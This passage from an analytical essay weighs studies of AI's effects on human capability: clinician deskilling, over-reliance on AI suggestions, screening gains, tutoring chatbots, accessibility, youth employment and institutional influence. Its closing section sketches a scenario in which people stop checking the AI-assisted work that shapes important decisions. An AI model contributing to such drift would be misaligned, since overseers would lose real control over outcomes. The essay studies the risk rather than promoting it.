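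Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, and say explicitly that it can happen without any loss of ability, so these figures don't measure lost practical reason. A man who has Claude write to his girlfriend every evening may still be able to write to her himself. To find out whether he had lost the ability, someone would have to see what he writes without the assistant. The study is therefore closer to Finnis's concern with how people actually direct their lives than to Nussbaum's concern with whether they could.

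### Skill among clinicians

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

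The 19 doctors were all very experienced, so a fall of six percentage points so quickly is striking. But the study didn't assign patients or clinics at random, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. The clinics had also become much busier, which could have made doctors less thorough. The study is therefore good evidence of a fall, but weaker evidence that using AI caused it.

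It also gives an example of the difference between a fall and a shortfall. A European guideline from 2017 set a minimum detection rate, under which doctors should find adenomas in at least 25 per cent of the people aged 50 or over whom they screen. The comparison is only rough because the Polish patients were a more varied group, but a fall from 28 to 22 per cent would take a rate below that minimum, while an equally large fall from 40 to 34 per cent would not.

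Relying on AI in the moment is a different problem from losing a skill. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. They had given too much weight to the suggestion, not forgotten how to read a mammogram, and might have done better by reading the image first.

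Patients care more about the diagnosis than about who made it. Trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Even if the Polish doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without AI, most patients, like the sailor with GPS, could still have been better off as long as the system was working and available.

### Gains in health, learning and access

A fair use of the lists must also count improvements. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read each image, and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. This is a gain in bodily health on Nussbaum's list. The trial is also much stronger evidence of AI's effect on detection than the Polish study is of its effect on skill.

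The evidence suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without one. Pupils with a version that gave hints and held back the answers solved 127 per cent more. In a later exam without chatbots, the pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI help, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the pupils without AI help.

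The practice sessions alone would have suggested a large improvement in both groups. The exam measured what pupils could do by themselves, which is closer to the internal capability that schools are supposed to develop. The same technology eroded that capability or left it intact, depending on a fairly simple design choice.

Access may be the clearest gain. A blind man can point his phone at a letter and hear it read aloud, and a deaf woman can read live captions of a meeting. In London and Heidari's terms, $Q_i$ now contains things it did not contain before. The blind man no longer has to ask a neighbour to read his bank statements, and he may be glad of the privacy, but he and the neighbour may also see less of each other. The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to expect that loss of contact, but it did not find that using AI makes people more independent. Two weeks after it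 ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer reported feeling more autonomous than the others. If the blind man does gain independence and lose company, a list with separate items for the two can record both, so that neither cancels the other.

### Jobs

AI had not come close to abolishing paid work by 2025. That year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to the least exposed. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

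Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than about 1 per cent. This is compatible with the American result, since hiring fewer beginners need not affect the pay of people who already have jobs. However, the American study compared occupations without an experiment, and young programmers also faced higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. The researchers tried to allow for shocks to particular firms and still found the fall. Both studies concern systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither is a safe guide to later effects.

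If the American result does reflect AI, a wage figure would understate the loss, because a first job is also where people learn the work. A hospital that hired no junior radiologists would lose nothing at first, because the senior ones could still check the AI system. Thirty years later it might have nobody who could. No individual's skill would have eroded, but the senior radiologists would have retired and younger people would have had no opportunity to become experts.

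### Influence over institutions

The fourth case, in which people get richer while their votes and labour stop mattering, has the least evidence. Sharma and colleagues suggest how it might begin. Before AI systems replace people outright, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their human members have stopped checking whether the results reflect their own values, important work could move away from human values while people still held all the posts.

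Employment figures, turnout, life expectancy and the Human Development Index would not show that people had lost influence over decisions, since a minister might still sign every order and a worker might still go to the office each day. It would be more useful to know how often the minister rejects a draft, and whether policy changes after voters replace a government or workers go on strike.
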